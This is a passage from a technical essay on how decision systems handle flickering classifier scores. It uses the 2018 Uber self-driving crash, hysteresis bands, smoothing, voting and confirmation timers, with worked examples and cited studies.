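The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how the suppression affected the impact. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. If the car had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared at once, it would have reached that point at about 18 miles an hour. With the limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have been going about 35. The software could no longer have stopped the car in time within its own limits, but braking at once would have reduced the speed of the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped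 short of the woman by braking fully about two seconds before impact. The label was changing for most of the time before that point.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone, on which she was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash. The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures against complacency (the tendency to stop watching automation that usually works) as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing.

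The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing safeguards. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its software drove, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that these features might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

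The findings describe the unstable label as a limitation that Uber should have expected and managed. The records indicate that flicker was one reason the software recognised the danger so late. Another was that it did not assign the pedestrian the goal of crossing the road. The delay was fatal because the suppression rule held back braking, Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled and the operator was distracted.

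### Keeping memory when the label changes

After the crash, Uber changed the software to predict an object's path from all its previous positions, even if the label changes. Uber also made crossing the road a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. It removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when that would only soften a crash. It also raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and left Volvo's safety systems on.

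Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the data from the crash. The NTSB reports that the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version included several changes. Because it labelled her correctly, the simulation did not test how well the retained history would have worked with a flickering label. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45 before the crash.

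Other systems avoid the problem by linking detections by position, so the label can change without starting a new record. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) applies this to animals in video. In one sequence, the classifier called a rabbit a swan and a cat before settling on the right animal. Linking the detections by the centre of each box produced a steadier label without retraining the classifier. Autoware reduces the problem for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, the labels that people on the road are most likely to move between, by using the same type of combined tracker for all three by default (Autoware Foundation, *autoware multi object tracker*).

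Memory can also keep the label itself stable. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tracked road users from the roadside and gave each one the label it had held for most of its track. This was right for 47 of 48 tracks, although some objects' labels passed through several classes while the system was estimating their size. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. A majority vote removes brief errors but makes a lasting error more stable. A car would have to use the majority of the labels so far, because the majority over the whole track is available only once the object has passed.

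Linking by position can also go wrong. When somebody gets out of a parked car, a tracker may attach the car's history to the person, and in a crowd it may swap two people's histories. *HiMAP* (2026) reports that most tracking methods score below 72% on IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker keeps the same identity for an object. *HiMAP* therefore rebuilds past paths from detections that carry no identity. Neither approach helps if the detections stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian after another car had hit her. The robotaxi tracked her only intermittently in the last two seconds.

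### A third outcome: uncertain

A rule can also have a third outcome for scores in the middle, such as slowing down, looking again or asking a person. In Wu and Yu's simulated stacking robot, the planner treats a relation between blocks as true if its score is above 0.7 and false if it is below 0.3. If the score of a relation that matters to the plan falls in between, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside before it acts. Wu and Yu tried five values for the upper threshold and always set the lower one to one minus the upper.

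| Upper threshold | Uncertain zone | Tasks completed | Average number of extra looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 82.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 88.0% | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 85.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 78.0% | 3.0 |

The robot acts on doubtful information if the uncertain zone is too narrow and spends too long looking if it is too wide. Each look removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty, so lowering it from 0.5 to below 0.3 takes two looks, and getting below 0.1 takes five. The robot sometimes looked again even with no uncertain zone, because a failed plan also triggers a look.

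The best threshold seems to depend on the quality of perception. In a harder test with models of household objects, the best value was 0.6. The paper also derives an optimal threshold of 0.73 from a formula, but this derivation is wrong. The formula puts the optimum at about 1/b, which is 0.21 for the fitted b of 4.73. Only the measured results therefore support 0.7, and they come entirely from simulation.

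Letting the robot look again raised its success rate from 86.0% to 90.7% in the main tests, and from 78% to 88% with the household objects. A closer view can make the two possibilities easier to tell apart. A third outcome that adds no new information is less useful, because the score may stay in the middle. Wu and Yu limit the number of attempts so that the robot does not keep looking forever.

A rule with a third outcome still has two thresholds where decisions can flicker. If the delivery robot creeps forward at scores from 0.4 up to 0.6 and stops at 0.6 or above, the ten scores from the pedestrian behind the van all produce "creep", and the six mode changes disappear. But if every score were 0.1 higher, the robot would change between "creep" and "stop" six times, in the same frames as before. If every score were 0.1 lower, it would change between "go" and "creep" six times. These changes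 are smaller than those between "go" and "stop", but whether there are fewer of them overall depends on how many scenes have scores near 0.4 or 0.6 compared with how many have scores near 0.5.

The uncertain zone works best where few scores fall. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (Noël, 2025) describes a check for language models that answer from retrieved documents. The check treats the links that the model forms between tokens as a network and measures how sharply the model's internal activity varies between linked tokens. In a small model, this measure averaged about 0.52 when the document supported a statement and 0.05 when it contradicted it, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each case. The check labels a statement as supported at 0.30 or above, contradicted at 0.15 or below, and uncertain in between. When the label is uncertain, the system can ask a person or retrieve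 more documents. If the scores cluster this tightly, each threshold is at least ten standard deviations from the nearest average, and noise should almost never cause a flip.

That evidence is thin. It comes from 118 statements built from templates, and Noël says ordinary conversation would need new thresholds. For the same model and layers, the paper also reports an average gap of only 0.035 between contradicted and supported statements, which is hard to reconcile with clusters 0.47 apart. Statements with no document scored about 0.51 whether they were true or false, so the same thresholds would accept all of them without any flicker.

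The published procedure also has no action for the uncertain zone. It keeps documents that score at least 0.30 and declines to answer if none scores above 0.15. If the best document scores 0.20, the procedure keeps no documents but still lets the model answer. Flicker around 0.15 would therefore switch the system between declining to answer and answering with no verified evidence.

Uber's action suppression was in effect a third outcome too, in which the car kept driving. Slowing down would have been safer in Tempe. When the label began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was about 72 metres from the point where it hit the woman. If it had started braking then at 3.5 metres per second squared, half its braking limit, it would have stopped in about 64 metres, even with the old limit on how fast braking could build up. But this is hindsight, and a rule that slowed the car for every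 nearby object with a changing label would also have caused needless slowdowns. The NTSB's published timeline cannot show how many.

### Soft and probabilistic rules

Rules can also use the scores instead of only the winning label. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that systems usually predict an object's path from its most likely class, which causes errors when, for example, a bicycle resembles a motorcycle. It describes HAICU, a method that gives the path predictor the probabilities of all the classes, which improves its predictions when the class is uncertain.

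An invented example shows why this reduces jumps. Suppose 2% of vehicles, 20% of bicycles and 80% of pedestrians in a certain position will enter the car's lane. An object scores 0.40 for "vehicle", 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "bicycle". A rule that takes the top label puts the chance of entry at 2%. Weighting each chance by its score gives

0.40 × 2% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 34%

If 0.06 then moves from "vehicle" to "pedestrian", the chance under the top-label rule jumps from 2% to 80%, while the weighted chance rises only to 38%. A car that brakes when the chance exceeds 10% would brake steadily under the weighted rule but switch its brakes on and off under the top-label rule. Braking would still flicker under the weighted rule if the weighted chance hovered around 10%.

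Evidence on how much soft rules help with whole tasks is weaker. In Wu and Yu's test with household objects, a method based on fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, completed 75% of tasks. A method that turned scores into true or false at 0.5 completed 72%, and their own method, with calibrated scores and extra looks, completed 88%. The three methods also perceived the scene differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of soft rules. Wu and Yu reported 50 trials, but 75% of 50 is not a whole number, so a gap of three points means little. Qian and colleagues compared probabilistic and true-or-false logic more cleanly in their landing drone, and they also found only a small gain.

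Soft rules still fail when the predictions they combine are wrong. Uber's software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay still, and it did not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Averaging those predictions would have given a steadier but still wrong forecast that the woman would stay out of the car's way.

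## Separate thresholds for switching on and off

Even soft rules end in a threshold. Hysteresis replaces that threshold with two, a higher one for entering a mode and a lower one for leaving it. While the score stays in the band between them, the current mode continues.

For the delivery robot, the thresholds might be 0.6 and 0.4. A score of 0.6 or more sets the mode to "stop", a score below 0.4 sets it to "go", and any score in between leaves the mode as it was. The program therefore has to store the previous frame's mode, which takes one bit, while a program with a single threshold doesn't need to store anything between frames.

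The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in 1881, from the Greek for "lagging behind", to describe magnetic materials. In 1934 Otto Schmitt, a graduate student, invented a circuit that works like the robot's rule, now called the Schmitt trigger. Its output turns on when the input voltage rises past one level, and turns off only when the voltage falls below a lower one. Engineers use it to clean up signals from mechanical switches, whose contacts bounce as they close. Many thermostats follow the same rule. To hold a room near 20°C, a thermostat might turn the heater on below 18°C and off above 22°C, because a single threshold at 20°C would switch the heater on and off constantly.

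The table shows four versions of the rule applied to the ten scores from the pedestrian behind the van. The robot starts in "go" each time.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.46 | |
| One threshold, 0.50 | go | stop | stop | go | go | stop | stop | go | stop | go | 6 |
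| 0.48 and 0.52 | go | go | stop | stop | go | go | stop | stop | stop | go | 4 |
| 0.47 and 0.53 | go | go | go | go | go | go | stop | stop | stop | go | 2 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | go | go | go | go | go | go | go | go | go | go | 0 |

The widest band removes the flicker, but only by keeping the robot in "go" while a person is half hidden in front of it. If the robot had started in "stop", the same rule would have kept it there for all ten frames.

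### How often the mode still changes

Let a be the probability that a robot in "go" switches to "stop" in the next frame, and let b be the probability that a robot in "stop" switches to "go". Over a long run the robot enters "stop" as often as it leaves. If it spends a share s of its frames in "stop", then (1 − s)a = sb, so s = a/(a + b). Adding the two kinds of change gives the flip rate per frame:

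2ab / (a + b)

With a single threshold, a is p, the probability that the score is at or above the threshold, and b is 1 − p, so the formula reduces to the earlier 2p(1 − p).

Suppose the score averages 0.5, with independent noise in each frame and a standard deviation of 0.05. At ten frames a second, a single threshold at 0.5 gives 5 flips a second. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 lie two standard deviations from the average. The per-frame switching probabilities a and b are then both 0.023, and the rate falls to 0.23 flips a second. Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 lie three standard deviations away and give about one flip every 74 seconds.

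The flip rate is at most twice the smaller of a and b, so flicker occurs only when the score can easily reach both thresholds. If the average score is exactly at the upper threshold of 0.6, the robot soon enters "stop" and leaves only when the score falls four standard deviations below that average, which happens about once an hour. The rule with a third mode, "creep forward", also has thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6, but at the same average score it flips five times a second because it doesn't store the current mode.

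The formula is exact only when the noise is independent from frame to frame. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.9 between frames, the decision changes roughly every 15 to 20 seconds, compared with every 4.4 seconds for independent noise.

### Choosing the band

A wider band delays the response to real changes. The table assumes the same noise and frame rate. The last column shows the average time a robot in "go" takes to stop after a person steps into partial view and the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

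| Thresholds | Mode changes while the average is 0.5 | Average time to stop once the average is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 5 a second | 0.10 s |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.6 a second | 0.12 s |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | one every 4.4 seconds | 0.20 s |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | one every 74 seconds | 0.63 s |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | one every 53 minutes | 4.4 s |

The first few steps add little delay. Going from one threshold to 0.4 and 0.6 removes 95% of the flicker and delays the response by a tenth of a second. The last step involves a 4.4-second delay, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels more than six metres. But hysteresis delays the response only when the evidence is weak. If the person walks into plain view and scores 0.9, the robot stops at the first frame under every rule in the table.

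A wide band also makes poor use of weak evidence, because it evaluates each frame separately. For a shift of two standard deviations and about one false stop an hour, the theoretical lower bound on the average delay is roughly five frames, but the widest band in the table takes 44. Forty scores in a row near 0.6 don't change the mode unless one of them reaches 0.7. This inefficiency is the main reason to combine hysteresis with smoothing.

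An engineer can measure the noise in the score by recording a scene in which nothing moves, but the noise in rain may be very different from the noise on a clear day. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.10, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 give seven times as many changes. Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 give about fifty times as many, or two every three seconds. The wider band still gives fewer changes than the narrower one, but by a much smaller factor than on a clear day.

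The right width in scores also depends on where the band sits. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in a language model's logits was about the same size whatever the probability. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 covers 0.4 logits on each side of its centre. A band of the same width in logits runs from 0.86 to 0.93 around a score of 0.9, and from 0.985 to 0.993 around 0.99. A band 0.2 wide around 0.9 would put the upper threshold at 1.0, and the system would practically never enter the mode. It is safer to set the width in logits and convert the thresholds to scores.

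### A guarantee when the error is bounded

If the noise has a known limit, hysteresis can rule out flicker. Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Eureka* for a system of AI agents that works on long research tasks. The system can assign part of a task to a specialised agent or leave it with a general one, and each change takes time and computation. It therefore estimates the value of keeping the specialised agent and compares the estimate with two thresholds.

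Suppose that the estimate is never more than η away from the true value. When the system switches on, the estimate is at or above the upper threshold, so the true value is at least the upper threshold minus η. When the system switches off, the true value is at most the lower threshold plus η. Between the two changes, the true value must therefore have moved by at least

band − 2η

If the band is wider than 2η, this number is positive, and noise alone can never cause two changes in a row. If the true value also moves by at most ρ per step, opposite changes are at least (band − 2η)/ρ steps apart. The total number of changes is at most

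1 + V / (band − 2η)

where V is the sum of all the true value's movements, up and down. Each change after the first uses up at least band − 2η of that movement. Multiplying the bound by the cost of one change limits the total cost of switching.

For the robot, the true value is the score the classifier would give the scene without noise. Suppose that noise moves the score by at most 0.04 and that the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. The noise-free score must then move by at least 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 between mode changes. If it moves by at most 0.01 per frame, mode changes are at least 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds, apart. If it moves by a total of 0.6 over a minute, the mode changes at most six times.

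The band must be strictly wider than 2η. Wong and colleagues show that with a single threshold and a true value exactly on it, errors of alternating sign can change the mode at every step. The same can happen with any band of 2η or less if the true value lies in the middle, because an error of η in either direction then reaches a threshold.

The guarantee holds only if the score's error never exceeds η. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1, but setting η to 1 would require a band wider than 2, which is impossible on that scale. Detectors do make errors of nearly 1. If an object in plain view scores 0.9 and then drops to 0.1 for a frame, the score crosses every band in the table above. Bell-curve noise has no limit, so a wide band makes false changes rare but not impossible. If an engineer sets η to the largest error in a test recording, the guarantee covers only that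 recording.

### Bands that favour caution

The two thresholds need not be equally far from 0.5. A robot could stop when the score reaches 0.5 and drive on only when it falls below 0.3. With the noise used above, it would stop for the half-hidden pedestrian after two frames on average, then almost never drive on while the person stood there. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, it would take an average of 4.4 seconds to stop and another 4.4 seconds to drive on.

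The cautious robot makes more needless stops. A shadow whose score averages 0.4 would keep it in "stop" half the time, but would hardly ever stop the other robot.

The band's position should depend on how much worse one error is than the other. If driving on when a person is there is nine times as bad as stopping for nobody, the two choices have equal expected harm at a calibrated score of 0.1. The band should then lie around that score, even though it is far from 0.5.

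The 2026 *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* monitors AI agents with a score that falls as they become less reliable, and it divides that score into ordered bands.

| Change | Score that triggers it | Score needed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to Watch | 85 or below | 88 or above |
| Watch to Alert | below 70 | 73 or above |
| Alert to Circuit-Break | below 50 | none; a person must confirm |

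The first two bands are about three points wide, so by the argument above they rule out flicker only if score errors stay below about 1.5 points.

The last row is a latch, a mode that ends only by an explicit reset. A latch is hysteresis with a lower threshold that the score can never reach. In the flip-rate formula, b and the long-run rate are both zero, because the mode changes once and then stays. A latch suits a decision that is dangerous to reverse by mistake, but it makes every false alarm last until the reset. If the robot latched "stop" at 0.7 and the score averaged 0.5, noise would stop it after 53 minutes on average, and someone would have to restart it.

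### Several labels

A classifier with many labels usually acts on the one with the highest score, so its choice can alternate between two labels with nearly equal scores. Here a margin serves the same purpose as the band between two thresholds. The system keeps its current label until another label's score exceeds the current one's by a set amount. Control engineers also use a version called scale-independent hysteresis, in which the new score must exceed the current one by a set ratio.

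Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the current label is "vehicle", with a score of 0.40. The label stays the same if "bicycle" scores 0.45 but changes if it scores 0.50. It then changes back only when "vehicle" leads by 0.10, so the difference between the two scores has to shift by 0.20, twice the margin. If noise can move each score by up to η, it can move the difference by up to 2η in either direction, so the margin has to exceed 2η to rule out flicker.

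In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested such a rule on a traffic-sign reader for cars. For each sign, the reader keeps the classifier's last five labels and locks one that appears at least three times with high enough average confidence. It changes a locked label only if a new one also appears three times and has an average confidence that is higher by a margin. A new label needs only two appearances to replace "unknown", because there is no earlier reading to preserve.

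On night-time video from Indian roads, the full system labelled 75.3% of the signs correctly and changed its label between 0.69% of successive observations of the same sign. Without the lock, accuracy fell to 65.2% and the flip rate rose to 2.23%. Much of the benefit therefore came from hysteresis, but hysteresis also needed the vote. When the system locked the first confident label without a vote, the flip rate was 1.24%, lower than with the vote alone, but accuracy was only 62.6%, worse than the 64.8% that the classifier reached by treating every frame separately. This version locked in brief mistakes and blocked later corrections.

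The margin can also grow with time. *Magic Pen* (2026) describes software that guesses whether someone marking up a document wants to draw, highlight or underline. Its first version changed mode when the last three classifications agreed, and it sometimes did so near the end of a long stroke. Requiring more agreement also blocked correct changes. In the revised version, a new mode needs 25% more consecutive classifications than the current mode has. If the current mode has 8 in a row, the new one needs 10.

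The growing margin works for a pen because strokes are short. After an hour of "go" at ten frames a second, a robot that applied the same rule would need 75 minutes of uninterrupted "pedestrian" before it stopped. The margin therefore needs an upper limit in any system that can stay in one mode for a long time.

### Why a cost of switching justifies a band

Besides absorbing errors in the score, a band can help even a decision-maker who measures everything perfectly. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that pays each time it enters or leaves a market, while the price of its product follows a random walk. The best policy is a pair of trigger prices. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leave only when the price falls below its running cost by more than the interest on the cost of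 exit.

The thresholds are separate because waiting has value. A firm that enters as soon as the price looks profitable may have to pay again to leave when the price falls the next month. By waiting, it keeps the chance to enter later and avoids the cost if the price drops. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses this to explain why real firms hold back until prices are well above average cost and then stay in business for long periods while losing money. Between the thresholds, doing nothing can be the right decision even when the other mode looks slightly better at the moment.

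Dixit found that even small costs produce a wide band. A simplified version, with no interest and equal costs in both directions, shows why. Let x be the current advantage of "stop" over "go" per second, and let it follow a random walk with variance σ² per second. Each change of mode costs c. The best rule changes to "stop" when x rises to some value h and back to "go" when x falls to −h. Let D(x) be the extra future cost of being in "go" instead of "stop". Inside the band,

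½σ²D″(x) + x = 0

At the edge, the gain from switching must just equal its cost, so D(h) = c, and a slightly earlier or later switch must bring no gain, so D′(h) = 0. The solution is D(x) = (h²x − x³/3)/σ², and putting x = h gives

h = (3cσ²/2)^(1/3)

The band's width grows with the cube root of the switching cost, so dividing the cost by 1,000 only divides the width by 10. If the cost is zero, the band vanishes and the best policy changes mode every time x changes sign.

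A score that fluctuates around a fixed average is not a random walk. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to a wide class of processes. The band still tends to widen with the cost of switching, but greater volatility can widen or narrow it, and more persistent shocks make established firms more likely to leave. This is consistent with the robot's case, where most noise in the score disappears within a few frames, so changing mode in response to noise would seldom be worthwhile.

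Leaving a state early is sometimes better than leaving it late. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) studies firms that invest in research with unpredictable results. Such a firm should still wait before investing, but it may do best to abandon a project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A robot that leaves "go" before the evidence favours "stop" behaves similarly, but to avoid a collision.

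The model also implies that a system that loses little from each switch needs little protection against switching. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for models that caption pictures and sometimes mention objects that are not there. A known correction reduces these mistakes but can spoil good sentences, so the system estimates the risk at each word or part of a word and uses two thresholds to switch the correction on and off. It was compared with two schedules that did not use the risk estimate and ran the correction 70% of the time. One chose each step at random, which means about 0.42 changes per step, and the other ran the correction in blocks, with 0.2 changes per step. Of the objects mentioned, 14.6% were wrong under the random schedule and 14.7% under the blocks, compared with 12.3% under the risk score and two thresholds. In this test, on 100 pictures, the timing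 of the correction mattered much more than the number of switches. Each switch does far more harm to a robot arm that restarts a 20-frame grasp after every change.

### What the stored mode costs

Inside the band, the mode may be out of date. If a person leaves and a lamp post keeps the score at 0.45, the robot with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 stays in "stop", although the lamp post alone would not have made it stop. The traffic-sign reader had a similar problem in rain. Its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was 54.1%, compared with 75.2% in the dry. Its recall (the share of signs that it read correctly, averaged over the types of sign) was 72.7%, about the same as in dry city traffic. Mishra and colleagues attribute the steady recall to locked labels that survived while the rain lowered the confidence of the detector, the separate component that finds signs in the picture.

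The starting mode also matters until the score first leaves the band. If the robot's computer restarts while the person stands behind the van, the initial mode determines whether the robot waits or drives on. Starting in "stop" is the obvious choice for a robot on a pavement, but not for a car that restarts on a motorway. Similarly, replaying a recording from the wrong starting mode can produce decisions that the real machine never made, a problem that testing single frames cannot reveal.

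Each hysteresis rule adds a stored bit, so five labels with one band each have 32 possible combinations of stored modes. Any of the 32 can apply when all five scores are inside their bands, so tests have to cover them all.

A rule with separate thresholds can treat identical scores differently. Suppose a bank freezes an account when its fraud score reaches 0.8 and unfreezes it when the score falls below 0.6. Two customers both have a score of 0.7 today, but one account is frozen because its score was 0.82 on Tuesday, and the other is open because its score has never gone above 0.75. This may be hard to defend to the customer or a regulator, since nothing about the customers' present situation explains the difference. The bank can still give a true reason, that the score reached 0.8 on Tuesday and has not fallen below 0.6 since, but only if it keeps the date and score of the last change along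 with the current ones.

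## Smoothing scores and waiting for confirmation

Hysteresis separately compares each frame's score with its thresholds, so it makes poor use of evidence that builds up over many frames. Rules that combine several frames use this evidence better. Some average the scores, while others count labels or wait before changing the decision. They all reduce noise by responding later.

### Averaging the score

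A moving average replaces each frame's score with the mean of the last n scores. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, this reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √n. The scores in the window are (n − 1)/2 frames old on average, so the result lags by that much. For example, a nine-frame average cuts the noise to a third and lags by four frames.

An exponential average moves part of the way from its old value towards each new score x:

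S_new = (1 − w) · S_old + w · x

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that a score k frames old has weight w(1 − w)^k. The sum of the squared weights, w/(2 − w), is the share of the variance that remains. The sum of each weight times its age, (1 − w)/w frames, is the lag.

| Weight w | Noise left (standard deviation) | Lag in frames | Moving average with the same noise and lag |
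|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 | 3 frames |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4 | 9 frames |
| 0.1 | 23% | 9 | 19 frames |
| 0.05 | 16% | 19 | 39 frames |

The two methods offer the same trade-off. The exponential average is popular because the program stores one number instead of a whole window.

Averaging alone does not stop flicker when the score hovers at the threshold. The ten scores from the pedestrian behind the van give five-frame averages, from frame 5 on, of 0.494, 0.498, 0.502, 0.496, 0.506 and 0.504. The range has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.012, but the averages still fall on both sides of 0.5. The command changes three times in those six frames, compared with four times for the raw scores. Successive five-frame averages share four scores, so their correlation is 0.8, and the formula arccos(r)/π predicts two flips a second instead of five. An exponential average with w = 0.2 gives the same predicted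 rate. With w = 0.05, the command still flips about once a second, and the average lags by nearly two seconds.

Smoothing helps much more when the score's average is some distance from the threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the average is 0.45, the raw score crosses 0.5 about 2.7 times a second. After smoothing with w = 0.2, the average is three standard deviations below the threshold instead of one, and the score crosses it about once every 50 seconds.

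### Votes, runs and hold timers

A majority vote works on labels instead of scores. The robot stops if more than half of the last n frames were at or above the threshold. A five-frame vote responds to a clean change two frames late. If each frame is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the vote is right 99.1% of the time. But if a poor view lowers each frame's accuracy to 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

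With an odd number of frames, majority voting gives the same result as comparing the median score with the threshold, because the median reaches the threshold exactly when more than half of the scores do. The median doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. If an object in plain view scores 0.9 but drops to 0.1 in two frames out of five, the mean is 0.58 and the median is still 0.9. *How to Suppress Nuisance Alarms in Industrial Plants*, published by the International Society of Automation, proposes median filters for alarms that switch on and off rapidly. One of its rules sets the window based on the false-alarm or missed-alarm rate that the plant can accept.

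A majority vote still flickers when the score is near the threshold. If each frame is equally likely to vote either way, two successive five-frame votes differ only when the four frames they share split evenly and the frame that leaves the window disagrees with the one that enters. The chance of this is 6/16 × 1/2, or about 0.19 per frame, so the decision flips nearly twice a second.

A confirmation timer is stricter. It changes the mode only after n frames in a row support the change. If each frame does so with probability p, independently, the expected wait is

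(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ) frames

To see why, suppose reaching n − 1 in a row takes E frames on average. The next frame completes the run with probability p, and otherwise the count starts again, so reaching n takes (E + 1)/p frames on average. Since reaching one takes 1/p, reaching n takes 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ, which equals the formula. The same sum gave 72 frames for the robot arm that restarted its 20-frame grasp after every label change.

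The table gives the average wait at ten frames a second. The left column is the time until a false stop if noise pushes one frame in ten over the threshold. The right column is the delay in stopping for a person in fairly good view, when nine frames in ten are over the threshold.

| Frames in a row | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0.2 s | 0.11 s |
| 3 | 1.9 min | 1.4 s | 0.37 s |
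| 5 | 3.1 hours | 6.2 s | 0.69 s |
| 10 | 35 years | 3.4 min | 1.9 s |

The middle column shows the weakness of the ten-frame timer. If a half-hidden person's score crosses the threshold in half of the frames, the timer takes more than three minutes to stop the robot, because a single low frame resets the count. Requiring only eight of the last ten frames to cross the threshold, for example, would tolerate two low frames.

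Engineers apply confirmation timers to learned scores too. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes software that follows a case event by event and predicts whether it will end badly. Its basic version raises an alarm the first time the predicted probability passes the threshold, even if the next event brings the probability back down. A "delayed firing" version waits until the probability has stayed above the threshold for several events in a row, and the designers tune the number of events together with the threshold.

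Moore, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *When is Enough Enough?*, tested such rules on neural networks that identify types of radio signal by reading 1,024 symbols in order. When one network answered as soon as any label scored above 0.99, it read less than 10% of the signal but was right only 54% of the time, compared with 83% after reading everything. The networks often gave one label a high score within the first few symbols, before they had much evidence. When a label had to stay above the threshold for a set number of symbols, the networks matched the accuracy they reached on the full signal while reading 20% to 40% less of it. The best settings typically set that number at about half the signal's length.

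A minimum hold timer keeps the mode fixed for at least H frames after each change, whatever the score does, so the mode can change at most once every H frames. With a hold of ten frames and a score that is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, the robot changes mode every 11 frames on average instead of every two. But the hold doesn't make the mode more likely to be right, and if a pedestrian appears just after a change to "go", the robot may not stop for a full second. Holding only "stop" avoids that delay, though the robot then spends about 85% of its time stopped in front of the ambiguous scene.

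Factory alarms commonly have both timers, called "on-delay" and "off-delay". The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes an electric motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. An on-delay ignores this surge but still reports a current that stays high. Ignoring the surge is safe because it is harmless, unlike the hazard in Tempe, where Uber's one-second suppression delayed braking.

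### Errors that come in runs

The figures so far assume independent noise, and neighbouring video frames seldom provide it. Let r be the correlation between successive frames, and let it decay exponentially with time. The share of the variance that remains after exponential averaging is then

w/(2 − w) × (1 + r(1 − w)) / (1 − r(1 − w))

An exponential moving average that gives the newest score a weight of w = 0.2 reduces independent noise to 33% of its standard deviation, with a lag of four frames. If the noise in consecutive frames has a correlation of r = 0.9, the same average reduces it only to 83%, and even w = 0.05 leaves 57%. The average removes variations that are short compared with its memory, so a shadow that lasts two seconds passes through almost unchanged.

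Correlated errors weaken confirmation timers more than they weaken smoothing. Suppose noise puts one frame in ten over the threshold, but a frame that follows a false one is itself false 90% of the time. A five-frame timer would give a false stop about every 14 seconds, compared with every 3.1 hours if errors were independent. A higher frame rate makes this worse if the timer counts frames, because five frames then span less time and are more alike.

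Voting among several classifiers on the same frame has a similar limit. If their errors all have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging n classifiers reduces the error variance to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of a single classifier's. With ρ = 0.5, averaging a hundred classifiers still leaves 71% of the standard deviation. In *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*, Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues (2023) explain that classifiers can fail together because a hazard that is hard for one to identify may be hard for another, and because they may share training data or the same kind of network.

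Abdelzaher and colleagues' system reports a hazard if any classifier does, so adding a classifier never raises the rate of missed hazards or lowers the rate of false alarms. If two classifiers each miss 10% of hazards, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they always miss the same hazards. The researchers therefore measure the error rates of every possible combination on test data instead of multiplying individual rates. Twenty classifiers have about a million combinations, which take around 20 minutes to process on one core of a laptop. The measured rates could be wrong for conditions missing from the test data, such as fog, which could make all the classifiers fail at once.

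### Adding up evidence

Votes and timers treat a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. A Bayesian filter instead weighs each frame by how strongly its score favours one situation over another. For the robot, the hidden state is whether a person is there, and the filter keeps a probability b for it. Between frames, it allows for a change:

b′ = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)c

Here c is the chance that a person arrives within one frame, and d is the chance that a person leaves. The filter then multiplies the odds, b′/(1 − b′), by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the new score is with a person there as without.

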